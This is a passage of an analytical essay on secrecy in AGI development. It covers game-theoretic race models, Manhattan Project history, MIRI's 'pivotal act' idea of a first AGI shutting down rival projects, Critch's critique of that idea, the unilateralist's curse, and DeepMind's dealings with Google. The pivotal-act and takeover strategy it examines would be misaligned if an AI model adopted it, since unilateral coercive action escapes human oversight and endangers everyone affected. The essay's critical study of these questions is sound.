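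If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that number. A team with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75, whatever its rival's capability. If both capabilities are public, the leader can set its safety level no higher than its lead. A leader at 1.5 with a rival at 1.4 has to drop to 0.1, because the rival would score 1.4 if it abandoned all precautions.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both are public |
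|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.4 | 25% | 90% |
| 1.5 and 0.4 | 25% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

When teams know each other's positions, a team that is far ahead takes fewer risks, but teams in a close race take more. In this example the second effect is larger, so the teams are safer if they don't know each other's positions.

This supports secrecy about how far along a lab is, which is different from secrecy about its methods. In the model, labs don't learn from their rivals' papers. But if the leader published a method that raised its rival's capability from 0.4 to 1.4, and both capabilities were public, the risk would rise from zero to 90%. This is a numerical example of Bostrom's worry about a closer race.

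Two features of the model limit its support for the argument from high stakes. First, a lab can't reach the zero-risk case by keeping secrets, because it still knows its own results, so the realistic comparison is between 33% and 42%. Second, the teams all have the same attitude to safety, so there is no Dr. Good among them. Secrecy makes the race safer in this model by calming every team down, and it would do so even if premise 3 were false.

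The result can also reverse. With *e* and *µ* both at 0.5, meaning less hostile teams with smaller differences in skill, the risk is 78% when capabilities are private and 67% when they are public. Armstrong and colleagues add in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. That loss of trust could matter more than anything in the table. With *µ* at 2, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk under public information from 42% to 23%. Two labs that became less hostile by being open would therefore be safer than two hostile labs that kept their secrets.

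### What later models change

In the 2013 model, the team with the best score always wins, so a tiny lead matters a lot. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck. Its number *m*, called decisiveness, describes how reliably better performance wins. A competitor whose performance is 0.1 better than its rival's wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6, and 99.8% if *m* is 60.

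When luck matters a lot, a competitor gains little by abandoning its precautions, so even close rivals tend to stay careful. In the main example, public information was safer than private information when *m* was below about 6 and more dangerous above that. The case for secrecy about capabilities therefore depends on how predictable the race is.

It is unclear whether decisiveness is high or low for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when nobody knows which approach will work. OpenAI's success in predicting some of GPT-4's performance suggests that decisiveness is high for AI, but an unexpected idea could still put a weaker lab ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to measure.

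In both models the competitors choose once and then find out who won, but real labs can watch one another and react. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that each advance until they decide to stop permanently. Advancing risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When that risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop provided the other does too.

If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, the outcome is reasonably good. If firms learn this only after a delay, a firm that stops lets its rival pull ahead while the danger continues. Both may then race until disaster strikes, because each expects that stopping would not make the other stop in time.

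But a small increase in transparency between two suspicious labs could do harm, even if a large increase could do good. In one of their examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. When news takes three units of time to arrive on average, both firms may still stop together at the start. When it takes one unit, this is no longer possible, because each firm would rather keep going until it sees the other stop. When it takes half a unit, cooperation becomes possible again, because a firm willing to stop first can expect a reasonable rival to follow quickly.

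*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a second paper by Fudenberg and Koh, lets firms slow down instead of stopping for good. The paper assumes that safety research advances at a steady rate and that the danger grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of that research. Firms can restrain themselves without a formal agreement if each knows that the other would respond to cheating by racing. But a firm that can keep a new model internal for six months can race unseen for that long. If safety research advances half as fast as a firm at full speed, the cheating firm emerges with a lead worth three months of full-speed work, which its rival can't undo by racing in return.

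Whether hidden capabilities change the outcome depends on the level of risk. When the risk is low, the firms in the paper's model race however quickly they learn of each other's progress. When it is high enough, they can hold back even with long delays in learning of it. In between, they can hold back only if the delay is short. The firms care only about profit, so this result doesn't depend on any of them being especially responsible. As one remedy, the paper suggests an embedded evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, to track a firm's internal progress.

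These are theories, and there is little direct evidence about how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves earned more in the short term but raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. A planned test of whether a higher maximum risk made people more careful found no significant difference between maximums of 60% and 90%.

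In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. Those who were behind also took more risks than those who were ahead. If labs behave the same way, secrecy might stop them from copying a rival's reckless decision, but it would also keep them from learning of a cautious one. The experimenters did not vary what participants knew about each other, so the study can't show which effect is larger.

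*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, gives some support to withholding methods. It finds that in a moderately hostile race, a state that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But a leader that shares nothing cannot make the kind of pact *The IAEA Solution* describes, in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard, in exchange, stays out of the dangerous field.

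### The physicists who tried to stop publishing

Physicists faced much the same choice in 1939. Chemists in Berlin had just split the uranium atom. If each splitting atom released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split other atoms, and the chain reaction might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that Germany would build one. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was also studying whether uranium released these neutrons, and suggested that physicists hold back such results.

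Richard Rhodes describes in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) how the appeal failed. Joliot's team published in March. In April it declined to stop, partly because the American press had already reported related work. The Americans then published their own results, and by the end of the month German scientists had alerted their government to the possibilities of fission. One group with a reasonable objection was enough to defeat the plan.

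American physicists began to conceal their results around 1940. Emery-Xu and colleagues connect the change to growing confidence that somebody could build a bomb. The most valuable secret was probably a measurement of graphite. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them, and Enrico Fermi and Szilard's group at Columbia University found that very pure graphite would work. Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish the measurement.

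In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite and wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable, probably because his sample was impure. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from a single plant in Norway. The unpublished figure would have given the Germans a reason to check their own. They had other problems, and it is hard to say how much this mistake hurt the project, but the case is a good example of secrecy keeping a useful method from a dangerous rival.

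Secrecy was much less effective against the Soviet Union. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American journals. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, as David Holloway recounts in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). Soviet spies later supplied details of the design. Harry Truman, then vice president, learned what the project was only after he became president in April 1945.

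Secrecy also helped sustain the mistaken belief that the United States was in a close race with Germany to build an atomic bomb. Haydn Belfield's 2022 essay *Are you really in a race?* describes how the Manhattan Project began as an effort to beat Germany to the bomb, although the Nazis decided against a comparable program. The physicist Joseph Rotblat wrote that this became evident toward the end of 1944. He asked to leave Los Alamos, but few of his colleagues did the same. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to act, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

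The German failure stayed hidden mainly because of German secrecy. But American secrecy meant very few people knew enough about the project to ask whether its original purpose still applied. Some of the scientists might have carried on anyway, since by 1944 there were other reasons to want the bomb.

Belfield's other case is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviets might have hundreds by 1959. Better information in 1961 showed that the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Khrushchev had apparently hoped that the Americans would give up once they thought they were far behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this failed because he never backed up his boasts.

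We judge these cases with hindsight. In 1939 even a modest chance of a Nazi bomb could have justified starting work, and nobody could have known how the German project would turn out. The stronger lesson is that it is very valuable to find out whether a race is really happening. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) accepts that not all sprints are mistaken, and recommends vigorous intelligence-gathering on rivals' capabilities and intentions.

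Publishing the graphite figure would have helped the Nazis, but if the Allies had learned the state of the German project in 1942, they would have lost their main reason to hurry.

### Kokotajlo's case against building AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who left OpenAI in 2024, used to think openness was dangerous because it would let someone like Dr. Amoral in Alexander's story win the race. In April 2025 he explained in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* why he had changed his mind.

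He expected that a company that built AGI would, by default, keep it secret for months while using it to speed up internal research. Perhaps a few dozen people would then be responsible for judging whether the system was safe. Company leaders and a few government officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

A rough calculation shows why the number of people matters. If a system has a hidden flaw and each expert who examines it has a 2% chance of noticing, 30 experts would find the flaw about 45% of the time, while 300 would find it more than 99% of the time. This assumes that the experts think independently. Thirty colleagues who share an employer and a deadline probably don't, so their real chance would be lower. (Outsiders would also do worse if the company let them see only a summary.)

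Kokotajlo objects on ethical grounds that the company would be risking everyone's lives, and perhaps gaining enormous power, without other people knowing there was anything to object to. By contrast, when OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2, anyone who disliked the decision could at least complain about it.

He changed his mind partly because secrecy would keep information from the public and most independent scientists, who might have caught a mistake, but not from the rivals it was meant to keep out. A rival government has spies, and a rival company can hire people away. In the formula, *d* would then be close to zero, while concealment would still do harm. The Manhattan Project is a precedent, since the Soviet Union knew about it when even the vice president had not been told.

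*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the problem look worse, because a thief could wipe out a substantial part of a lab's lead without stealing a whole model. But it also says that developers might become much better at security with the help of AI. Rivals also don't always learn what they want to know, as when the Germans never got the graphite figure. If a lab could keep its secrets from foreign governments, this part of Kokotajlo's argument would be weaker, though his worries about safety and power would not.

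He wanted the public and outside scientists to know what the most advanced systems could do and how safe they seemed, without the company publishing its model's weights, the numbers that would let anyone run a copy. In Bostrom's terms, this means being open about capabilities and risks while keeping dangerous code private. This approach would preserve most of the benefit that secrecy had in the graphite case.

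The best argument for keeping a system's capabilities secret is that knowing about them would itself help a rival. Before the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American satellite program. The launch changed that, and the first American satellite followed four months later. A public demonstration of AGI might similarly persuade governments to spend vast sums on catching up. Spies might already have told them about the system, but a spy's report is easier to doubt than a demonstration. If the leading developer needed six months without pressure from rivals to make its system safe, a demonstration could deprive it of that time.

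This reply is strong if three things are true: a less careful rival is close behind, the rival doesn't already know what is being kept secret, and the leader would spend the time on safety. In Kokotajlo's scenario the leader spends the time building more powerful systems, so the public gets the risks of secrecy without the pause that was supposed to justify secrecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that racing is likely to promote secrecy and so make it harder to debate the dangers in public. In the longer run, people who don't know how advanced the systems are will have little reason to press for an agreement to slow down.

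Even where the reply succeeds, it only justifies delaying the public announcement. The company could still tell an embedded evaluator about the system as soon as it knew what the system could do. With the company's consent, the evaluator could then assure rivals that the company was keeping to an agreed pace, without revealing the company's methods. A single leak would undo the arrangement, but the company already runs that risk with every employee who knows about the system.

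## Pivotal acts and the secrecy they require

Secrecy can keep a developer ahead for a while, but its rivals will go on building AI, and one of them may eventually build something catastrophic. Some people in and around MIRI concluded that the leader would have to use its lead to end that danger permanently, through what they called a pivotal act. This takes more secrecy than staying ahead does, because the developer has to hide its methods and, if others would try to stop the act, its intentions too.

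### Strict and loose meanings

Yudkowsky's original definition is demanding. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on a website that explains ideas in alignment, reserves the term for actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The entry compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any person. Red aces are good and black aces are disasters. Changing the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable, but too small a change to be pivotal.

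By this standard, neither curing cancer nor proving the Riemann hypothesis is pivotal. An act can be pivotal without stopping anyone from doing anything. In one of Arbital's examples, a limited AI copies fifty researchers' minds into computers and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal. They would do about 27 years of work a day, so they could study alignment without rushing.

In the looser and more common sense, a pivotal act means using the first aligned AGI to prevent anyone else from building an unsafe one. The forum writer Raemon complained in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022) that people were stretching the term further, to cover anything that delayed AGI by a few years. A commenter replied that a delay could qualify if somebody had a plan for using the time.

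Arbital defines "pivotal act" narrowly so that researchers can't pass off ordinary work as world-saving. The narrow definition also helps in judging secrecy, because under a looser one a lab could call almost any commercial lead a step toward a pivotal act.

### Reasoning backward from a good future

In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) asked how a good future would be most likely to come about, then what would have to happen before that, and so on back to the present. Slightly condensed, the chain runs:

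1. To reach a good long-run future, humanity must avoid committing itself to a mistaken idea of what it wants. It needs a stable period in which to work that out.
2. The stable period can't begin until the "acute risk period" ends, meaning the time during which somebody might cause an existential catastrophe with AGI.
3. Ending that period takes some new technology, and the likeliest way to get it soon enough is to have an AGI do a small set of science and engineering tasks.
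4. This should be a minimal aligned AGI, with no more capability than the tasks require, since each extra capability makes alignment harder.
5. Its builders must understand how it works, and must be far enough ahead to spend a substantial amount of time on safety. MIRI called a project that was fit to do this "operationally adequate".
6. Before any of this, leading researchers must steer toward kinds of AI that people can align.

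MIRI's own research was meant to help with the last step. It did not believe that any operationally adequate project existed.

At least two readers thought the chain was MIRI's plan. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, replied in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that it described what MIRI would be "least surprised to see happen in the world, conditional on good outcomes". MIRI was not trying to develop AGI. Other readers had mistaken "minimal aligned" for "minimally aligned", and he explained that developers should work extremely hard on safety and keep the system's capabilities low.

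The first clarification matters because the most likely explanation of a success is not always the best thing to attempt. As an invented example, imagine 100 possible futures. In 40, a single project tries to end the danger by itself, and it succeeds in 6. In another 20, many countries try together, and they succeed in 4. A single project accounts for 6 of the 10 good futures, but its attempts succeed only 15% of the time, compared with 20% for the countries. A lab that read MIRI's chain as advice could therefore choose the worse option, even if every step in the chain was correct.

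### What an adequate project would hide

Yudkowsky set out the conditions for an adequate AGI project in November 2017, after an AI researcher asked him what a good one would look like. MIRI published his answer in May 2022 as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. It lists trustworthy command, research closure, strong operational security, commitment to the common good, an "alignment mindset", and enough resources to compete. The first three are the most directly related to secrecy.

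Research closure is an organization's ability to keep its results inside a trusted group. At the lowest of Yudkowsky's grades of closure, staff can get away with not publishing a discovery that would make AI more powerful, though colleagues may think them arrogant for supposing it matters. At the grade he considered adequate, everyone on the project agrees with closure and learns only what they need to know.

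Operational security keeps outsiders from stealing what the project keeps secret. The lowest grade only requires that random people can't wander through the building. At an adequate project, a major government would need to make an unusual effort to steal the work quietly.

These standards follow from Yudkowsky's forecast that the leading project would spend at least a year with an AGI it could not yet align well enough to perform even the least demanding act that would end the danger. During that time, anyone who got the code could remove its safeguards, run it at full power and destroy the world. He also guessed that leaked ideas would let a rival build an unsafe AGI with a tenth of the labor. If a careful project took 200 people five years, a rival with 200 people would need only six months, so a single leak could wipe out a lead of a year or more. If AI improves more gradually, or defenders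 can contain a stolen system, a leak would still do harm but might not be fatal, and the case for such strict closure would be weaker.

Trustworthy command means the people with legal and practical control of the project understand the danger and can be relied on to act accordingly. According to Yudkowsky, the board of an adequate project would not object to the technical leaders having a way to erase the AI if the board suddenly decided to release it to everyone. This limits the board's power without deceiving it, since the board accepts the arrangement in advance.

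But the condition also gives a project a reason to keep secrets from any authority that has not accepted such limits. At the highest grade, no local authority can step in and undo the safety measures. Yudkowsky thought reaching this grade might be possible if, say, the government of Iceland came to understand the situation and protected a project. He did not suggest deceiving governments, but thought that trying to arrange such protection would probably make things worse. A project that took this view would have little reason to tell officials what it was doing. Its secrecy would then rest on the interference half of premise 4 as well as on information hazards.

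Yudkowsky expected the first AGI to be too weak to defend itself against a true superintelligence, so its operators would have to watch every other AI project closely. They could veto any later use of very advanced AI, including uses that might shape the whole future. He therefore said they needed "real actual moral humility with policy consequences" and should not do everything that seemed to them like a good idea.

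Outsiders probably couldn't check for this humility, because the other conditions keep them away from the evidence. Yudkowsky also doubted that many people could judge the technical side. He wrote that getting the right mindset into a new project "essentially has to go through trusting me or Nate Soares", though he did not rule out a project led by Paul Christiano. This narrows the responsible-actor premise to a few named people. He may have been right about who understood the problem in 2017, but given his 2008 warning about corrupted hardware, he would presumably want somebody else to confirm it.

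However, the document does not excuse the labs of the time. Yudkowsky wrote that there was "no good guy group in AGI", and he judged that both DeepMind and OpenAI fell well short of an adequate project. Closure and security are the easiest conditions for a company to put in place. A lab that had them but lacked trustworthy command and a commitment to the common good would be as secretive as an adequate project without the features that were supposed to justify the secrecy.

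MIRI kept this account of the ideal secret project private for more than four years. According to Bensinger, the staff wanted to release it but repeatedly failed to produce a revision they liked. They eventually published a nearly unedited draft as part of a push to share more of their thinking, because they had come to believe that candid conversation made a good outcome more likely.

### Critch's case against the intention

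In April 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch criticized plans of this kind in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, describing them as plans for an AGI developer to shut down all other AGI projects by force, including non-violent force such as sabotage or threats. He said he had met at least a dozen people who seriously favored such plans. He did not think that DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic favored them, which relieved him.

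Critch argued that such a plan does damage long before anyone carries it out. In his view, the developer has to hire people who will at least tolerate a "highly adversarial stance toward the rest of the world", and the team will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions in good faith. As the team grows, its members will know one another less well and start to worry that a colleague might turn against the plan. If they get a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

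When staff change jobs, rival labs will also learn that the developer is willing to invade their property. They will be afraid, partly for their own safety, and will take more risks to get ahead. Labs that might have slowed down will now have a reason to race, so the plan makes premise 2 truer.

A developer might avoid frightening its rivals by keeping its plan secret, but it would have to hide the plan from everyone who might leave and talk, which in practice means most of its own staff. And once people know that some developers have considered pivotal acts, they can reasonably suspect any very secretive lab. A lab that hides only its training methods might then frighten its rivals as much as one planning to attack them.

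Critch also thought the argument for pivotal acts contained a fallacy. He agreed that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the world let every project continue, one would probably build an unsafe AGI. But it doesn't follow that the first developer to succeed must stop the others by itself. Well before it had AGI, that developer would probably have other surprising systems, which it could show to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible. Those people could then help regulate AI.

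He thought humanity should develop ways to forcibly disable hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI got loose on the internet, but that AGI developers should not be the ones planning to do it. Policing is a rough parallel. Most people want the police to be able to break down a door, but would object if a company gave itself the job of breaking down its competitors' doors.

### Whether cooperation is harder

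John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that the world had not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or deadly, despite plenty of frightening demonstrations and ideas for regulation. He thought AI would be much harder to regulate, because everyone knows what a plague looks like and nobody stands to make a fortune from gain-of-function research. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for the most dangerous gain-of-function research, but this was not a worldwide ban.

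Yudkowsky said more bluntly that it sounded "obviously impossible in real life" for humanity as a whole to develop the emergency powers Critch described, and he challenged Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first.

Other commenters thought one example was too few. Governments may not see gain-of-function research as a threat to themselves, but they plainly see AI as important to their power. In October 2022 the United States imposed sweeping limits on AI chip exports to China, which shows that a government will accept large costs to control AI. However, a policy aimed at a rival is weak evidence that the two countries would cooperate.

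Critch answered that Wentworth was still ignoring the harm done by the intention. Wentworth accepted that it did some harm, but said what mattered was which approach would reduce the chance of extinction more. He believed, without offering a calculation, that aiming for a unilateral act made a successful pivotal act more likely by several orders of magnitude, even after accounting for other people's reactions.

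Much of this disagreement probably comes from how likely each side thinks catastrophe is without a pivotal act. Suppose an attempt either ends the danger or causes a catastrophe. Someone who expects catastrophe 95% of the time without the attempt should favor it if it has more than a 5% chance of working, while someone who expects catastrophe only 20% of the time should demand a chance above 80%. The people planning such an act would probably be unusually pessimistic about the world and unusually optimistic about themselves, and both would make a desperate plan look better to them.

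Another commenter doubted that a unilateral act would be easier. The commenter argued that even if a developer destroyed other labs' chips, governments would treat it as an enemy and rebuild. To make the act last, the AI would have to defeat or persuade every government, and an AI that could safely do that would not be minimal. Wentworth agreed that destroying the chips once would not be enough, but suggested that some other act might not anger governments. Yudkowsky has made a related point with the phrase "There are no pivotal weak acts". In his view, an AI weak enough to be safe for that reason would be too weak to stop every other AGI project.

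### Sharing the work among many institutions

Critch proposed an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). He agreed that humanity needed to change course sharply, but wanted many people and institutions to bring the change about in separate steps, which he called a pivotal process. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and ran a part.

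Critch thought this would be safer because it would not change the whole world at once. He also thought it would be easier, since nobody would have to staff a lab with people willing to violate other people's boundaries, and rivals would have less cause for alarm. He did not claim that humanity would manage it.

Yudkowsky responded that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused. He said he had used the example of burning all GPUs, the chips used to train AI, "to be frank about these things being scary".

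I think he is right that a shared process could still be coercive, and Critch did not say what would happen to a country that refused. But a unilateral act has to be hidden from more people. A developer planning one has reason to hide it from everybody who could interfere. A process that depends on several states and companies can't be secret from them, so each has a chance to notice a mistake or refuse to take part. Those states and companies could still withhold technical details from the public.

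A commenter on Raemon's post objected to the search for heroic acts in general. Armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor, but nobody designs a nuclear plant around that possibility. A plant's safety comes mostly from many layers of protection, each of which stops some failures from spreading. Another commenter replied that AGI was unlike anything before it, and that people who relied on this rule of thumb could die in the one case where it failed.

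### The unilateralist's curse

A well-meaning developer might still decide to act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why such decisions go wrong more often than the people making them would expect. Suppose several actors could each take some step, and all of them care only about the common good. The step is in fact harmful, but each actor has a probability *p* of mistakenly judging it to be good. If there are *N* actors and they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

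1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

With five actors and an independent 10% chance of error each, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41%. The table compares this with the result if the same actors voted and went ahead only with a majority.

| Number of actors | Chance that someone acts alone | Chance that a majority votes to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
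| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 61% | 0.09% |

Nobody in this model is selfish or biased. The step happens too often because the most optimistic actor decides for everyone.

The unilateralist's curse is a reason to be cautious about publishing. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy let a small elite make policy without proper scrutiny. Similarly, if five labs independently discover a dangerous training method, it becomes public if even one of them is optimistic enough to publish it. MIRI's policy of not publishing by default was a reasonable response to this problem.

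But the unilateralist's curse is just as much a reason not to act, and a pivotal act is a much larger step than publishing a paper. If five labs could each attempt one, the first to try is likely to be the one that most overestimates how well it has aligned its AI. A developer that cites the curse as a reason to keep its methods secret can't consistently trust its own judgment about whether to use them on everyone else.

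Joseph Rotblat's case involves both kinds of decision. In 1939 he realized that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. This set off the British atomic project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

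The curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block something that requires everyone's cooperation. Suppose five labs would all be safer if each disclosed how advanced its systems were, but an agreement to do so would collapse if any one refused. If each lab has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking disclosure harmful, there is again a 41% chance that the agreement fails, this time because a lab acts unilaterally by keeping its secrets.

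The most direct remedy is for the actors to share what they know and why they disagree. If that doesn't settle the disagreement, they can vote or defer to an institution they all accept. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines.

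Secrecy blocks these remedies because labs can't deliberate about a plan they don't know about. It also weakens the remedy that requires no communication, in which each actor discounts its own optimism. The right discount depends on how many others are in the same position. In one version of the model, where a typical error in estimating the benefit is 1, a lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. A developer that doesn't know how many hidden rivals it has can't tell which threshold applies.

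Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that the disputed step may be disclosing information, in which case a lab could spread the dangerous information by asking others about it. They suggest that an actor in this position imagine how the others would vote. That is better than nothing, but people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. Labs could often do better by describing a discovery in general terms, such as how much it would speed up training, and asking whether a method like that should be published.

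Voting would help less if the labs made the same mistakes. In the extreme case, where all five are wrong together or not at all, the chance of a harmful step is 10% with or without a vote. Labs that hire from the same small community and read the same essays may be closer to this case than to the one in the table.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to take an action only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. A vote among AGI developers would therefore exclude anyone who declined to build AGI because it seemed too dangerous, which would tilt the result toward action. It would also exclude the billions of people whom a pivotal act would affect.

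*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses history to make the strongest objection to deferring to the group. Many advances began with someone most contemporaries would have voted down. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote that included outsiders might have gone Ellsberg's way. They also suggest that people in the past were often too deferential, so the curse may have moved them closer to the right amount of independence.

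Ellsberg's leak gave the public information and left others free to respond. A successful pivotal act would leave them much less able to respond, because its purpose is to stop them from doing something, perhaps permanently. The historical record of mavericks therefore supports whistleblowers more than it supports a developer acting in secret.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepted the theory but argued that existing institutions usually keep the problem under control. A chemist who finds a promising drug should normally pass it on despite some doubts, because later trials are designed to catch dangers. The curse is worst where no such checks exist, especially with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies. Armstrong thought that future AI would combine all three. He also noted that scientists defending gain-of-function research on flu viruses had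 relied on internal reviews and on reviewers whose priorities were close to their own. A project that met Yudkowsky's standard of closure would have trouble finding outside reviewers with different priorities.

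## Keeping advanced AI from governments and corporate owners

An AI lab's government and owner are usually the outsiders with the most power over it. Either could catch a serious mistake, but could also take the technology away. A lab that keeps its work secret from them relies mainly on the interference half of premise 4, the claim that they would make things worse if they knew.

A government might use AGI to watch its citizens or to keep a leader in office. Rulers have always needed many soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. AI systems doing the same jobs might never refuse. A government could also seize the technology, as the United States did with nuclear energy in 1946, when Congress put nearly all sensitive information about it under federal control no matter who had discovered it. Or it could mishandle AGI, such as by ordering a lab to remove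 safeguards that officials didn't understand. A parent company can dismiss a lab's leaders, reassign its computers and sell its models to customers the lab would have turned away.

The opposite argument is that only a state can protect AGI. A start-up can't run counterintelligence against foreign spies, and it has no mandate from the people whose lives it is risking. Both arguments could be right, because the government best able to protect an AGI might also be its most dangerous user.

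Neither argument justifies concealment on its own, because a lab that distrusts a government or an owner can instead decline to work for it, bargain with it, sue it or criticize it in public.

### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the lab's founders tried to settle in advance who would control AGI. Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google*, in The Economist's magazine *1843*, described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that both companies had signed in the year before the sale. According to a person familiar with the deal, it gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that technology might exist. Another source said that all three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, sat on the board. The other members' names were not public. DeepMind would not answer detailed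 questions about the agreement, but said that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

The founders were open with Google, which signed the contract, but the public didn't learn of the agreement for about five years. The information-hazard argument can't explain this secrecy, because the names of the people who would control AGI wouldn't help a reckless developer the way a training method might. Ordinary commercial confidentiality might explain it. The secrecy weakened the agreement, because nobody outside the two companies could ask whether Google was keeping to it.

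The founders then sought a more complete separation. Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2021, and later in her book *Supremacy* (2024), that they spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure. At a company retreat in Scotland in 2017, they told staff that DeepMind would become a "global interest company". They considered using the legal form of a nonprofit, because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build.

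Google refused, telling DeepMind that the idea made no sense given how much money Google had put in, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a 2021 article in The Verge about Olson's reporting. DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019 alone. In April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over. A separate board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's future work. DeepMind's spokesperson said only that the two companies had explored different structures over the years, and that DeepMind had operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support. Olson did not report what had become of the original Ethics Board.

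Google has drawn the lab closer since then. In April 2023 it combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Google DeepMind (2023) said this would speed up progress and help it develop more capable systems safely. In August 2026 Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, runs daily operations and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that three DeepMind engineers saw this as a loss of independence. A Google spokesperson disagreed and said the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

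The founders' worry about military use also proved reasonable. Time magazine reported in 2024 that they had made Google promise, as a condition of the sale, never to use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes. In February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. But Hassabis had co-written the post announcing the 2025 change, so Google was not simply overruling a founder.

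It is hard to say whether an independent DeepMind would have been safer. The Ethics Board limited Google's power partly by giving power to three founders, and one of them, Suleyman, now runs AI at Microsoft. An arrangement that depended on those three people would have needed replacing within a few years. The founders also had much more leverage before the sale, when they could refuse it, than afterward, when their main threat was that staff would leave.

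Nothing in these accounts suggests that DeepMind ever hid a research result from Google. It asked Google for independence, did not get it, and kept working. Google had paid for the research, and the founders' only justification for deceiving it would have been their own opinion that AGI would be safer under their control. Someone who believed that Google's control of AGI would be catastrophic might still say the founders lacked courage.

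### The "countries plan"

OpenAI's founders had worried about an "AGI dictatorship", yet around 2017 some of the company's leaders discussed raising money by getting governments to compete for its technology, an idea known internally as the "countries plan". Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the plan in The New Yorker in April 2026, and the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes much of their account in *OpenAI #16*.

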